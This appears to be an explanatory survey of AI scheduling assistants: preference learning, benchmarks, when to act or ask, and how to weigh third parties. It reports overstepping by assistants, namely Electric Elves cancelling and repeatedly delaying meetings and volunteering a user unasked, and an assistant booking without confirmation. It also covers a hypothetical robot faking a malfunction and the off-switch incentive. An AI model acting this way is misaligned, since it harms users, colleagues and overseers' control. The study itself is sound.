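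|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Her manager | 95% | 73% | 57% | 15% |

When a user is under pressure to accept a request, accepting is weaker evidence of what they prefer, and refusing is stronger evidence. If Maya turns down a late meeting with her manager, the assistant can be 85% sure that she dislikes late meetings, compared with 73% if she turns down one with a colleague.

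Ignoring the pressure leads to larger errors as the evidence accumulates. Suppose Maya accepts five late meetings from her manager. An assistant that treats her acceptances as free choices becomes 99% sure that she likes late meetings, while one that allows for the pressure is 79% sure. Under that pressure, someone who disliked late meetings would still accept all five about a fifth of the time.

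The example assumes that the assistant knows how much the manager's wishes affect Maya's choices. In practice it has to estimate this too, and it can only if the requests vary. If Maya accepts her manager's meetings at any hour but declines late ones from colleagues, the assistant can separate her own preference from her manager's influence. If only her manager ever asks for late meetings, the assistant may be unable to tell whether she accepts them because she likes them or because her manager asked.

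Oh and Smith built an early version of this correction into their program, which had data on everyone's rank in the organization. They assumed that people show their preferences more truthfully when negotiating with someone of lower rank, so the program kept separate records of confirmed meeting times according to the rank of the person who asked, and took rank into account when combining them. But rank accounts for only part of social pressure. Daniel works for a supplier and isn't on Maya's organization chart, yet she may feel obliged to accept his times because he has already moved a call for her.

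Whether the assistant should correct for the manager's influence depends on what it is deciding. If the manager asks for another late meeting, that influence is still present, and the assistant can reasonably predict that Maya will accept. When the assistant looks for a new time for Daniel's call, the manager's wishes no longer apply. An assistant that had become 99% sure that Maya likes late meetings might propose Thursday at five, and Daniel would lose part of his evening because of a preference Maya may not have.

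The same arithmetic applies to corrections. Suppose the assistant has already booked a five o'clock meeting, and undoing the booking would take Maya 2 points of effort. The assistant should be only 57% sure that she likes late meetings if she leaves the booking alone, but 85% sure that she doesn't if she undoes it. An assistant that treats every uncorrected booking as a success will therefore be too confident about her preferences.

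### PEARL and CalConflictBench

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a user's priorities from a long series of calendar decisions. Its benchmark, CalConflictBench, drew on interviews and real calendars to create ten invented users in two invented organizations. Each user has a role, such as PhD student or software engineer, and a set of priorities that the model cannot see.

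Each user's test consists of 104 decisions spread over a year. In the main version, the model must accept exactly one of five clashing events each time. It gets the details of the events, an organization chart and up to 20 of the user's previous decisions. Only one choice counts as correct, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

In one case, a PhD student has to choose between an equipment check, a planning meeting, a session on a data script, a reading group and a résumé workshop. The correct choice is the equipment check, because faulty equipment could spoil the student's experiments and the other events can wait. The student's earlier choices also favoured urgent work over routine meetings.

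GPT-5 was wrong on 42% of first decisions and 35% of all 104 decisions. None of the ten other models had a lower error rate over the whole year. Some started well and did worse later, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was wrong on 30% of first decisions but 38% overall. The first-decision figures rest on few cases, so Li and colleagues also compared the first quarter of the year with the last. By this measure, GPT-5's error rate fell by 9% and no model's fell by more than 16%. They also found that showing a small model, Qwen3-8B, more past decisions did not consistently help.

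Li and colleagues then developed PEARL, a training method in which the model keeps written notes about the user. The notes are a list of up to ten short strategies, which might include "puts deadlines ahead of routine meetings". The list starts empty, and the model can read and rewrite it before each decision.

Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward for each correct decision and each valid answer. It also earned a reward for using its notes, which was weighted more heavily early in the series to encourage it to work out the user's priorities, and one for ranking the correct event near the top, which was weighted more heavily later.

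| Version of the same small model | Wrong decisions, out of 104 | Fall in error rate from first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| No notes or extra training | 45% | −3% (a slight rise) |
| Notes, but no extra training | 41% | 5% |
| Trained on correct answers, no notes | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% |

PEARL's error rate was about 55% lower than the best alternative's. Notes alone made little difference, so the model seems to have needed training in how to write and use them.

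Part of the gain may come from learning what people in each role usually put first. Training on correct answers treated every decision as a separate example, yet it cut the error rate from 45% to 27%. Li and colleagues took their training and validation data from one pool of 40 invented users, whose priorities followed fixed rules for each role. PEARL's improvement over the year suggests that it also learned about individuals, but it might do worse in an unfamiliar organization. Real people sometimes decline meetings for reasons no calendar shows, such as tiredness.

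The benchmark scores only whether the model accepts the event that the user would put first. Other people's interests count to the extent that the model's instructions mention the impact on others and some users' priorities include looking after their staff. But the score doesn't reflect how declining the other four events affects the people involved in them. The correct answer would be the same even if the reading group had already moved twice to suit the student. Maya's assistant could therefore get a perfect score on her Thursday clash without considering whether the manager's group or Daniel could more easily find another time.

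Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the best of them would probably be wrong less than 35% of the time. Li and colleagues also assumed that each user's priorities stay the same all year.

### Changing and contradictory preferences

A simple way to handle changing preferences is to give old evidence less weight. Kozierok and Maes planned to test gradually reducing the weight of older evidence. Suppose Maya accepted eight late meetings a year ago and has declined three in the past month. If all eleven decisions count equally, the assistant estimates that she accepts late meetings 73% of the time. If evidence loses half its weight every two months, the estimate is about 5%.

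The second estimate is better if Maya has changed for good, perhaps because she now collects a child from school. But if she declined the three meetings because of a temporary deadline, the first is better. The assistant can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, studied conflicts that an assistant cannot settle from its memory. In August 2026 they released a benchmark, TANGLE, with 541 cases about 40 invented people. Each case gives the model 8 to 11 relevant memories, six distracting ones and an ordinary request that leaves out the fact needed to resolve the conflict. There are three types of conflict:

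| Type of conflict | What makes the memories disagree | How it might arise for Maya | Average score out of 20, from two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-partitioned | Each preference holds only in a certain context | She picks quiet restaurants with clients and lively ones with friends, and her dinner request doesn't say who is coming | 14.8 and 15.0 |
| Source-contradiction | Different sources disagree, and it is unclear which to trust | Her settings rule out meetings after four, but her calendar is full of them | 11.9 and 11.6 |
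| Behaviour-oscillation | The behaviour keeps changing without settling | She has started and abandoned meeting-free mornings three times | 10.8 and 10.1 |

No single answer is correct, so two language models judged how well each response handled the conflict. They gave up to four points for each of five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing a suitable degree of confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. Two people also scored a sample of responses, and their scores were within one point of each other 86% of the time.

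Yang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in CalConflictBench. The best averaged less than 15 out of 20. All five were better at identifying a conflict than at asking about it. The gap was widest when the user's behaviour had changed over time. In those cases, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for describing the history accurately but only about 0.7 for asking a useful question. Such a model might correctly recount Maya's three attempts at meeting-free mornings, then block her mornings for the rest of the year without asking whether she wants that.

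These scores reflect a benchmark that rewards caution. For a restaurant booking that Maya can cancel with one click, the assistant may serve her better by making a sensible guess than by carefully discussing her contradictory tastes.

An assistant may never see the conflict. Many assistants use a memory system, a program that extracts short notes from past conversations and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Yang and colleagues compared four such systems. The best preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases, but the worst two did so in less than half. Often a system kept a fact but lost its context. From "Maya likes lively restaurants when she's out with friends", for example, it might keep only "Maya likes lively restaurants". The assistant would then book a noisy restaurant for her clients without noticing that anything was missing.

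Fixed rules don't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tried following the most recent memory, the majority of memories, or a fixed ranking of sources. Each rule picks one answer and discards the reason for the disagreement. In the context-partitioned cases, the majority rule produced a tie 28% of the time.

A two-step procedure gave better results, though not with every model. It clearly helped Claude Sonnet 5 but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model first decides how to handle the conflict, for instance by giving a conditional answer or proposing a trial that is easy to reverse, and then writes its response. For Maya, a trial could mean that the assistant blocks her mornings for the next two weeks and sees whether she keeps to them.

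### Habits and endorsed preferences

If Maya's settings rule out meetings after four but she keeps accepting them, the assistant has to decide which evidence to follow. The setting may be out of date, or she may be accepting late meetings out of habit when, on reflection, she would rather go home. In the second case, the setting shows the preference she endorses.

Most of the systems described above would rely on her behaviour. Oh and Smith explicitly follow the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Choices have real consequences for the person who makes them, while a rule is easy to write and may never have been realistic. People can also be poor at describing their own preferences. In PTIME's trials, users' answers correlated only weakly with their "true" preferences as the researchers measured them. Berry and colleagues also note that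 asking people about their preferences can change them or create new ones.

The main objection to the noisy-choice model is that it treats departures from a person's preferences as random errors. Random errors tend to cancel out as the assistant sees more choices, but a habit biases choices in the same direction every time. More data then makes the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion, as with the five meetings that Maya accepted from her manager. The model could include a term for habit, but the assistant may not be able to tell from her choices alone whether she accepts late meetings because she likes them or out of habit.

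The assistant can also strengthen a habit. Suppose it offers Maya three meeting times she likes equally, but being first on the list is worth an extra 2 points because she is in a hurry. With β at 1, she will pick the first time 79% of the time. If the assistant concludes that she prefers that hour and keeps listing it first, it will seem to predict her choices very well. To avoid this, it could vary the order and keep its own bookings separate from the choices Maya made herself.

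But an assistant can make worse mistakes if it acts on what it thinks the user "really" wants instead of what she does. If it decides that Maya needs her evenings free and starts declining her manager's meetings, it replaces her judgement with its own, and she may have good reasons for accepting those meetings. A user who keeps breaking her own rule may have changed her mind about it.

Written notes like PEARL's could help with this, although Li and colleagues used them only to improve predictions. If the assistant showed Maya the note "accepts meetings after five", she could delete it, or change it to "accepts meetings after five only when my manager asks", a condition the assistant might not learn from years of her calendar.

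## When should it act on its own, and when should it ask first?

An assistant usually has to act on a probability, however much it has learned about its user. Suppose a colleague proposes a five-person meeting on Tuesday at six, when Maya's calendar shows a gym session. Based on her past choices, the assistant is 80% sure she wouldn't mind missing the gym. It can accept, decline, or ask her.

### Comparing the three options

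Say that accepting is worth 5 to Maya if she doesn't mind and −30 if she does, perhaps because she waited weeks for this session with a trainer. Declining is worth 0. A question interrupts her, which costs 2. If p is the probability that she doesn't mind, the expected utilities are:

- accept: 5p − 30(1 − p)
- decline: 0
- ask: 5p − 2

The last line assumes Maya answers correctly and the assistant does what she says. When p is 80%, accepting is worth −2, declining 0 and asking 2, so the assistant should ask. Accepting is the worst option even though Maya probably doesn't mind, because she could lose six times as much as she could gain. Asking is better than declining when p is above 40%, and accepting is better than asking only when p is above about 93%.

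The other four people in the meeting can't settle their own plans until Maya replies. If each of them loses 0.75 while waiting, asking causes a total loss of 5, and accepting is better than asking only when the assistant is more than about 83% sure. But that loss equals the most Maya could gain from the meeting, so declining is better than asking at 80% and at every other level of confidence short of certainty. The assistant should therefore decline until it is about 86% sure, and accept above that.

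Declining also inconveniences the colleagues, who have to find another time. If that counts as a loss of 1 for each of them, asking narrowly becomes the best option again.

| What counts, at 80% confidence | Accept | Decline | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's gains and losses only | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Also the colleagues' wait for her reply | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Also their trouble if she declines | −2 | −4 | −1.8 |

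The lower two rows count the colleagues' losses in full, and whether an assistant should do that is a separate question.

### LookOut

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built this kind of calculation into a scheduling program called LookOut, which he described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

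Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the action, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. Asking is typically best at intermediate probabilities, because it does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want the action, but is less useful if they do.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating, so LookOut should require a higher probability that she wants help before it acts. Failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, so the threshold should be lower. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

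LookOut could also do part of a task. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the right week and left the rest to the user. Maya's assistant could similarly mark the Tuesday slot as tentative.

Mistakes did little harm, since LookOut only drafted appointments in the user's own calendar and she checked each one before saving it. Horvitz could therefore leave other people out of the calculation.

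### Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave their software assistants much more power in a system called Electric Elves. Each user's assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, tracked the user's location, moved or cancelled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered the user to give talks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong.

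The first version learned from examples, as the Calendar Apprentice had. It learned one set of rules for what to do and another for whether to ask first. When the rules told it to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room with no idea whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. Once the system was running around the clock, they recorded four serious errors:

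- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The 50 delays followed a rule that Friday had learned and applied correctly. Each delay was reasonable for the user, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

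Scerri and colleagues redesigned Friday to plan a whole sequence of steps. It might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if she didn't reply, ask again, and only then decide for itself. The value of a decision was its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it. The calculation included the time colleagues spent in the meeting room and the disruption of moving a meeting, which depended on the number of attendees. Friday could not delay any meeting more than three times.

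In one case, a small meeting with the user in her office, acting without asking was worth 14.8 in the researchers' model, while asking for a while and then acting was worth 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277, because the penalty for keeping people waiting grew exponentially.

The researchers also varied how much harm waiting did to colleagues and counted how often Friday would ask. As the harm increased, Friday asked more often at first, then less often. When waiting did little harm, Friday could safely decide for itself, and when it did a lot, Friday couldn't risk getting no reply. The proposed meeting at Maya's gym time is an example of the second case, because the harm of keeping colleagues waiting outweighed the benefit of asking.

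Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. After the redesign, it never repeated the four serious errors. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. However, the users belonged to a research group that included the system's developers, who had chosen the numbers for their colleagues' time. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

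### The assistance game

Russell and colleagues give a more general reason for a machine to ask. They model the relationship as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version with one decision. The machine can carry out an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it proposes the action, the person can allow it or switch the machine off.

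Let U be what the action is worth to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. So proposing it is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, while deciding alone is worth the average of U, or 0 if that is higher:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

In Maya's case, the first term is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The second is 0 because accepting has a negative expected utility, so the assistant would decline. Deferring to her is therefore worth 4, minus the burden of the question. Before that subtraction, the value is never negative. If Maya stops an action, it was bad for her, so a machine that works for her loses nothing by being stopped. A machine that treats its objective as certain lacks this reason to defer and may even have an incentive to disable its off switch.

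The argument also applies to actions nobody has discussed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine that doesn't know whether its user values some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. So if Maya's assistant doesn't know why the gym session is in her calendar, it has a reason to leave it there.

One objection is that an assistant defers based on its own uncertainty, which may be lower than it should be. An assistant that ignored the pressure from Maya's manager became 99% sure that she likes late meetings, when the evidence supported only 79%. With the same stakes as the gym case, it would accept without asking because it calculates an expected utility of 4.65. At the correct 79%, accepting has an expected utility of −2.35, and asking Maya would have exposed the mistake.

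Developers can't fix this by making every machine very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a machine defer more but also less useful. A machine helps the person most when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

The argument also depends on people knowing what is good for them. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a machine will defer to them only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Adults make mistakes too, especially when they approve requests without reading them. If Maya approved a third of the requests she would object to on reflection, asking about the gym would be worth 0 instead of 2, no better than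 declining.

Users also tire of questions, which the basic game treats as free. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose scoring personal agents as

score = U − λP

where U is the value delivered minus running costs, P is the user's effort in supervising the agent, and λ is the weight on that effort. They measure P against the effort of doing the task without an agent, so a P above 1 means that the agent creates more work than it saves. The score has no term for the effort of colleagues who are waiting for a reply.

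### Assistants that start work unasked

The newest assistants keep working between conversations and look for things to do without being asked. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of initiative. An assistant can prepare material without showing it to the user, suggest an action for her to review, or act without confirmation.

In one study, 30 people read and rated scenarios about AI personal assistants. In one of them, a user wants to confirm every review session for a language class before it goes into her calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking. The session fits her schedule perfectly, but she didn't get to confirm it. After lapses like this, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. It rose by only 1.27 points when an assistant went back to respecting the user's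 wishes.

Timing also affected whether participants accepted help. They accepted help that competed with their current work only 27% of the time, even when it was correct, but accepted help prepared overnight 98% of the time, even if they had to correct it in the morning. Participants were judging written scenarios, and people might react differently to an assistant of their own.

Current models often misjudge how much initiative a user wants. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in simulated situations lasting 7 to 10 days, with users who had different preferences about each task. The best, Claude Opus 5, chose the user's preferred level of initiative 52% of the time. The main tests ran without extended reasoning, but turning it on for GPT 5.6-Sol improved the work and did little to improve the choice of when to ask.

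Whether people want an assistant to ask first depends on the action. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that many wanted AI to do much of a task but leave the final say to them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. The students most wanted to give approval before the agent emailed a professor, rating this 4.65 out of 5. Although the stakes were higher when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, the students felt less need to approve that first, perhaps because they could check the result themselves.

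Some students regretted delegating a task even when the result was good, because the agent had acted without showing them what it was about to do. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the demand for approval to actions being both irreversible and visible to others. But the email task was the only one that sent anything to another person, so the study can't separate the two causes.

### How reversibility changes the answer

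Suppose the meeting at Maya's gym time is three weeks away, so nobody needs a quick reply, and she can withdraw an acceptance. A mistaken acceptance is then worth −3 instead of −30. The assistant is still 80% sure, but accepting is now worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4, compared with 2 for asking. With these numbers, accepting is better than asking whenever the assistant is more than about 33% sure.

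This works only if Maya notices the acceptance in time and withdrawing it does little harm to anyone. Maya can withdraw with one click, but her four colleagues may already have arranged childcare or turned down other plans. If each loses 3 when she withdraws, accepting is worth only 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1, and asking is again the better choice.

An assistant can often do the reversible part of a task first and ask just before the irreversible step. It can compare flights and fill in the booking form, then stop before paying. Some products already work roughly like this. Wu and colleagues report that Meta's Muse asks permission before sending messages or making purchases. They also describe a work trip that clashes with a parent-teacher meeting the user promised to attend. The assistant should first look for a later departure, and ask the user only if neither commitment can move.

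### Standing permissions

A user who has to approve every message will soon want to settle some questions in advance. Electric Elves already let users do this. Some forbade their assistant, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading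 private data.

| Who decided what needed approval | Requests for approval per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed it | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A language model | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. If Maya approved unwanted requests at that rate, asking her about the gym would be worth −2, the same as accepting without asking. Setting rules didn't reliably save time either.

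But people sometimes want an action they didn't request. All 31 people whose rules led the assistant to ask whether to phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many might have welcomed the call. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between that group and the language-model group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

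Permissions may work better if the system records their limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which reuses an earlier approval only while a new action stays within the same bounds. Under such a system, Maya's approval of a $250 room in Boston wouldn't cover a $400 one. In a test with 16 people, ConLeash allowed 42% of actions based on earlier approvals. For assistants that keep running, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes separate settings for whether the assistant may stay active after a task, start new work unasked, or expand into other applications. Maya could then let her assistant watch for flight delays without letting it start managing her inbox.

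When an assistant has to ask, the request should make the consequences clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action and recipient, and the combined effect of this step and earlier ones. If Maya has said not to share her travel dates with suppliers, "Send calendar link to Daniel?" looks harmless unless the request adds that the calendar now contains her Boston trip.

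*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to withdraw permission at any time, and that assistants should get extra confirmation before making irreversible payments or sending messages that materially affect third parties. But withdrawing permission doesn't undo what has already happened. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent shares its user's address with a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant still has the address, and if the user then calls off the search, other agents working on the booking may continue as though they still had permission.

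## How much weight should other people's interests get?

Maya can let her assistant act for her, but she can't consent on behalf of the people it inconveniences. Suppose she asks it to move a meeting with three colleagues. Moving it to 4 p.m. would give her a benefit of 6 and her colleagues a combined loss of 8, because the meeting would overlap with when two of them collect their children. Moving it to 11 a.m. would give her a benefit of 4 and them a combined loss of 2. To choose, the assistant needs a rule for how much weight to give the colleagues' losses.

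### Pure loyalty

A purely loyal assistant considers only its user's interests, so it picks 4 p.m. The economist Robin Hanson defends such assistants in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a 2020 book review. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) comes close to the same view, arguing that all the benefits of an agent's actions should go to the principal and that developers should train agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law.

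One argument for loyalty is that it earns trust. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that people tell more to an assistant they trust, which lets it serve them better. They add that an assistant could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

Loyalty also protects the user from pressure. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, an agent is selling a car for an owner who won't take less than $12,000. The buyer offers $11,500 in cash and mentions having two other cars to see that afternoon, and the agent gives in. An assistant that gave weight to every loss the other party claimed would be easy to exploit in the same way.

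Much of the case for loyalty, however, is about conflicts between users and developers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should owe users a duty of loyalty because an assistant built to keep people engaged may flatter them when it should disagree, and users can't reliably tell. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) makes a similar case for treating assistants as fiduciaries, people such as guardians who must put someone else's interests first. These are good reasons for the assistant to put Maya ahead of its developer, but they don't show that it should put her ahead of her colleagues, who aren't trying to make money from her.

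### Impartial concern

An impartial assistant gives everyone's gains and losses the same weight. It picks 11 a.m. over 4 p.m. because 11 a.m. produces a net gain of 2 and 4 p.m. produces a net loss of 2. This follows the utilitarian view of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Gabriel and colleagues discuss a similar framework for language assistants by Askell and colleagues (2021), under which an assistant would always try to satisfy the interests of the group.

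The basic argument for equal weight is that an hour lost by a colleague matters as much as an hour lost by Maya. People usually reply that morality lets them favour themselves and their friends, because they have their own lives to lead. That reply doesn't apply to a machine. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, points out that we don't require people to die to save others, but will certainly require robots to sacrifice their existence to save human lives. But when an assistant gives up its time for strangers, its user goes without help.

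### Russell's objections to both extremes

Russell tests both positions with stories about an invented owner, Harriet, and her robot, Robbie. In the first story, Robbie is loyal only to Harriet. She has agreed to meet the secretary-general at half past seven, forgetting that her twentieth-anniversary dinner is at seven, so Robbie arranges a "computer malfunction" that delays the secretary-general's plane.

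If Harriet cares about other people, a loyal Robbie would never do this, because she wouldn't want it. If she is indifferent to them, making her legally liable for what Robbie does isn't enough, according to Russell, because Robbie would delay planes in ways nobody could detect. The law also doesn't prohibit many unpleasant acts, such as pushing into the queue at the supermarket or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People seldom exploit every gap in the law, partly because they understand the moral principles behind it and partly because they aren't clever enough to find all the gaps.

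In the second story, Robbie is impartial. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell concludes that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would benefit no one.

Hanson objects to the first story, arguing that if most people had such robots, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, so Robbie would find it hard to steal or jump queues. This is plausible where the victims have capable assistants and can see what happened. Such monitoring helps less when the victim is someone like Daniel, who may have no assistant and would never learn that Maya was also free on Friday morning.

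Russell's answer to the second story is that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid, or that society should compensate her when it wants Robbie's help elsewhere. But if loyalty depended on price, richer users could buy assistants that gave less weight to everyone else's interests.

Another possible solution is to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. A reader commenting on Hanson's review points out that a utility function can treat changes for the worse differently from changes for the better, given some idea of the status quo. If Robbie had to avoid causing losses but didn't have to provide every possible benefit, he could stay and cook, since his cooking makes nobody in Somalia worse off. But this rule would also let him walk past the person having a heart attack. An assistant would also need a duty to help in an emergency when it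 is present and the burden on its user is small.

### Loyalty within limits

The third view is that an assistant may favour its user as long as it doesn't deceive people, break rules or do serious harm. Similarly, a good lawyer argues only the client's side but doesn't lie to the court, and a good secretary gets the boss a convenient slot without making up an emergency.

Gabriel and colleagues hold a version of this view, writing that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours either the user at society's expense or society at the user's expense. Despite their paper's title, Aguirre and colleagues also hold a version of this view, because they want to require some minimum weight on other people's interests. Russell likewise thinks a loyal machine is hard to defend unless it also considers the preferences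 of people other than its owner.

The limits don't have to be absolute. In an example from Aguirre and colleagues, a user on the way to hospital asks a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. The assistant might remind the user that speeding is illegal and then let the user accept responsibility.

Most everyday requests fall well inside such limits. Gabriel and colleagues note that many writers appeal to Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. They describe harm as injuring people or setting back important interests in which those people have rights. By that standard, choosing either 4 p.m. or 11 a.m. harms no one, so the principle permits both, and the assistant still has to choose between them.

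### The weighted sum

A simple rule for choosing is

score = user's gain − w × others' loss

where w is the weight on others. Pure loyalty sets w at 0 and impartiality sets it at 1. For Maya's meeting, 4 p.m. scores 6 − 8w and 11 a.m. scores 4 − 2w.

| Weight on others | Score of 4 p.m. | Score of 11 a.m. | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 p.m. |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 p.m. |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Tie |
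| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 11 a.m. |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 11 a.m. |

The scores are equal when w is one third, which is the difference in Maya's gain (2) divided by the difference in her colleagues' loss (6). Any higher weight favours 11 a.m., so people can agree on what the assistant should do even if some think the colleagues should count half as much as Maya and others think they should count equally.

Finding a better option often matters more than getting the weight exactly right. Suppose the assistant looks further and finds that 1 p.m. is worth 5 to Maya and inconveniences her colleagues by 1. That is better than 11 a.m. for both sides, and it beats 4 p.m. at any weight above one seventh. An assistant with a weight of 0 has no reason to keep looking, because 4 p.m. is already the best time for Maya. It also has no reason to consider her colleagues when choosing between two times that suit her equally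 well. Even a small weight gives it a reason to do both.

The exact weight matters more when the options are few and bad. If the only alternative to 4 p.m. is leaving the meeting where it is, the assistant should move it at any weight below three quarters. For Daniel's call, Thursday at five was worth 7 to Maya and −4 to Daniel, and Friday at nine was worth 5 and −1, so the two times score equally at a weight of two thirds. An assistant with a weight of one half would therefore spare the three colleagues but schedule the call during Daniel's evening.

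The weighted sum can't replace the limits, though. If Robbie steals $100 from a stranger, Harriet gains 100 and the stranger loses 100. If the stranger's interests get half the weight of Harriet's, the theft scores 50. Hanson argues against Russell that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal for her. Equal weights don't reliably prevent this either, since the theft would still score above 0 if Harriet needed the money more. An assistant that uses a weighted sum therefore also needs a rule against stealing, and should apply the sum only to the options that such rules allow.

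### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The sum assumes that Maya's 6 and her colleagues' 8 are on the same scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) emphasizes that anyone who adds up utilities has to compare them between people. Many economists have thought such comparisons impossible. Russell cites William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anybody being able to tell, and Kenneth Arrow, who held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning.

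The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because an error in the scale has the same effect as a change in the weight. If the assistant underestimates the colleagues' losses by half, it will treat 4 p.m. as a loss of 4 for them and 11 a.m. as a loss of 1. It will then choose 4 p.m. at any weight below two thirds, when the correct cutoff is one third. A developer who sets the weight at 1 but halves the colleagues' losses by mistake has in effect set it at one half. Observing more choices won't fix this, because choices alone don't show how strongly a person feels.

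Russell is more optimistic than Jevons and Arrow. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that a machine could start with broad assumptions about them and refine these through observation. He mentions measuring brain activity and using a common unit such as time, of which everyone has roughly the same amount. Time is the obvious choice for meetings. The assistant could estimate that one colleague would lose forty minutes to a 4 p.m. meeting and another would lose ten. But forty minutes may mean a late fee at the nursery for one person and a slightly later dinner for another, so the assistant would do better to ask about large losses than to rely on the number of minutes lost.

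Another way to combine preferences, the Nash product, avoids the problem of scale by multiplying people's gains instead of adding them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts it with the utilitarian sum. Suppose one plan gives Maya 10 and Daniel 1, and another gives each of them 5. The first plan has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the second has the higher product, 25 to 10. If Daniel's numbers were all a thousand times larger, the second plan's product would still be 2.5 times the first's. But the product works only when everyone gains compared with some fallback, such as having no meeting, so it can't be used to decide how much a colleague should lose for Maya's convenience.

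### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. It concerns someone who makes decisions for a group, and it starts from three assumptions:

1. Each member of the group ranks risky options by expected utility.
2. So does the decision-maker.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, the decision-maker is indifferent too.

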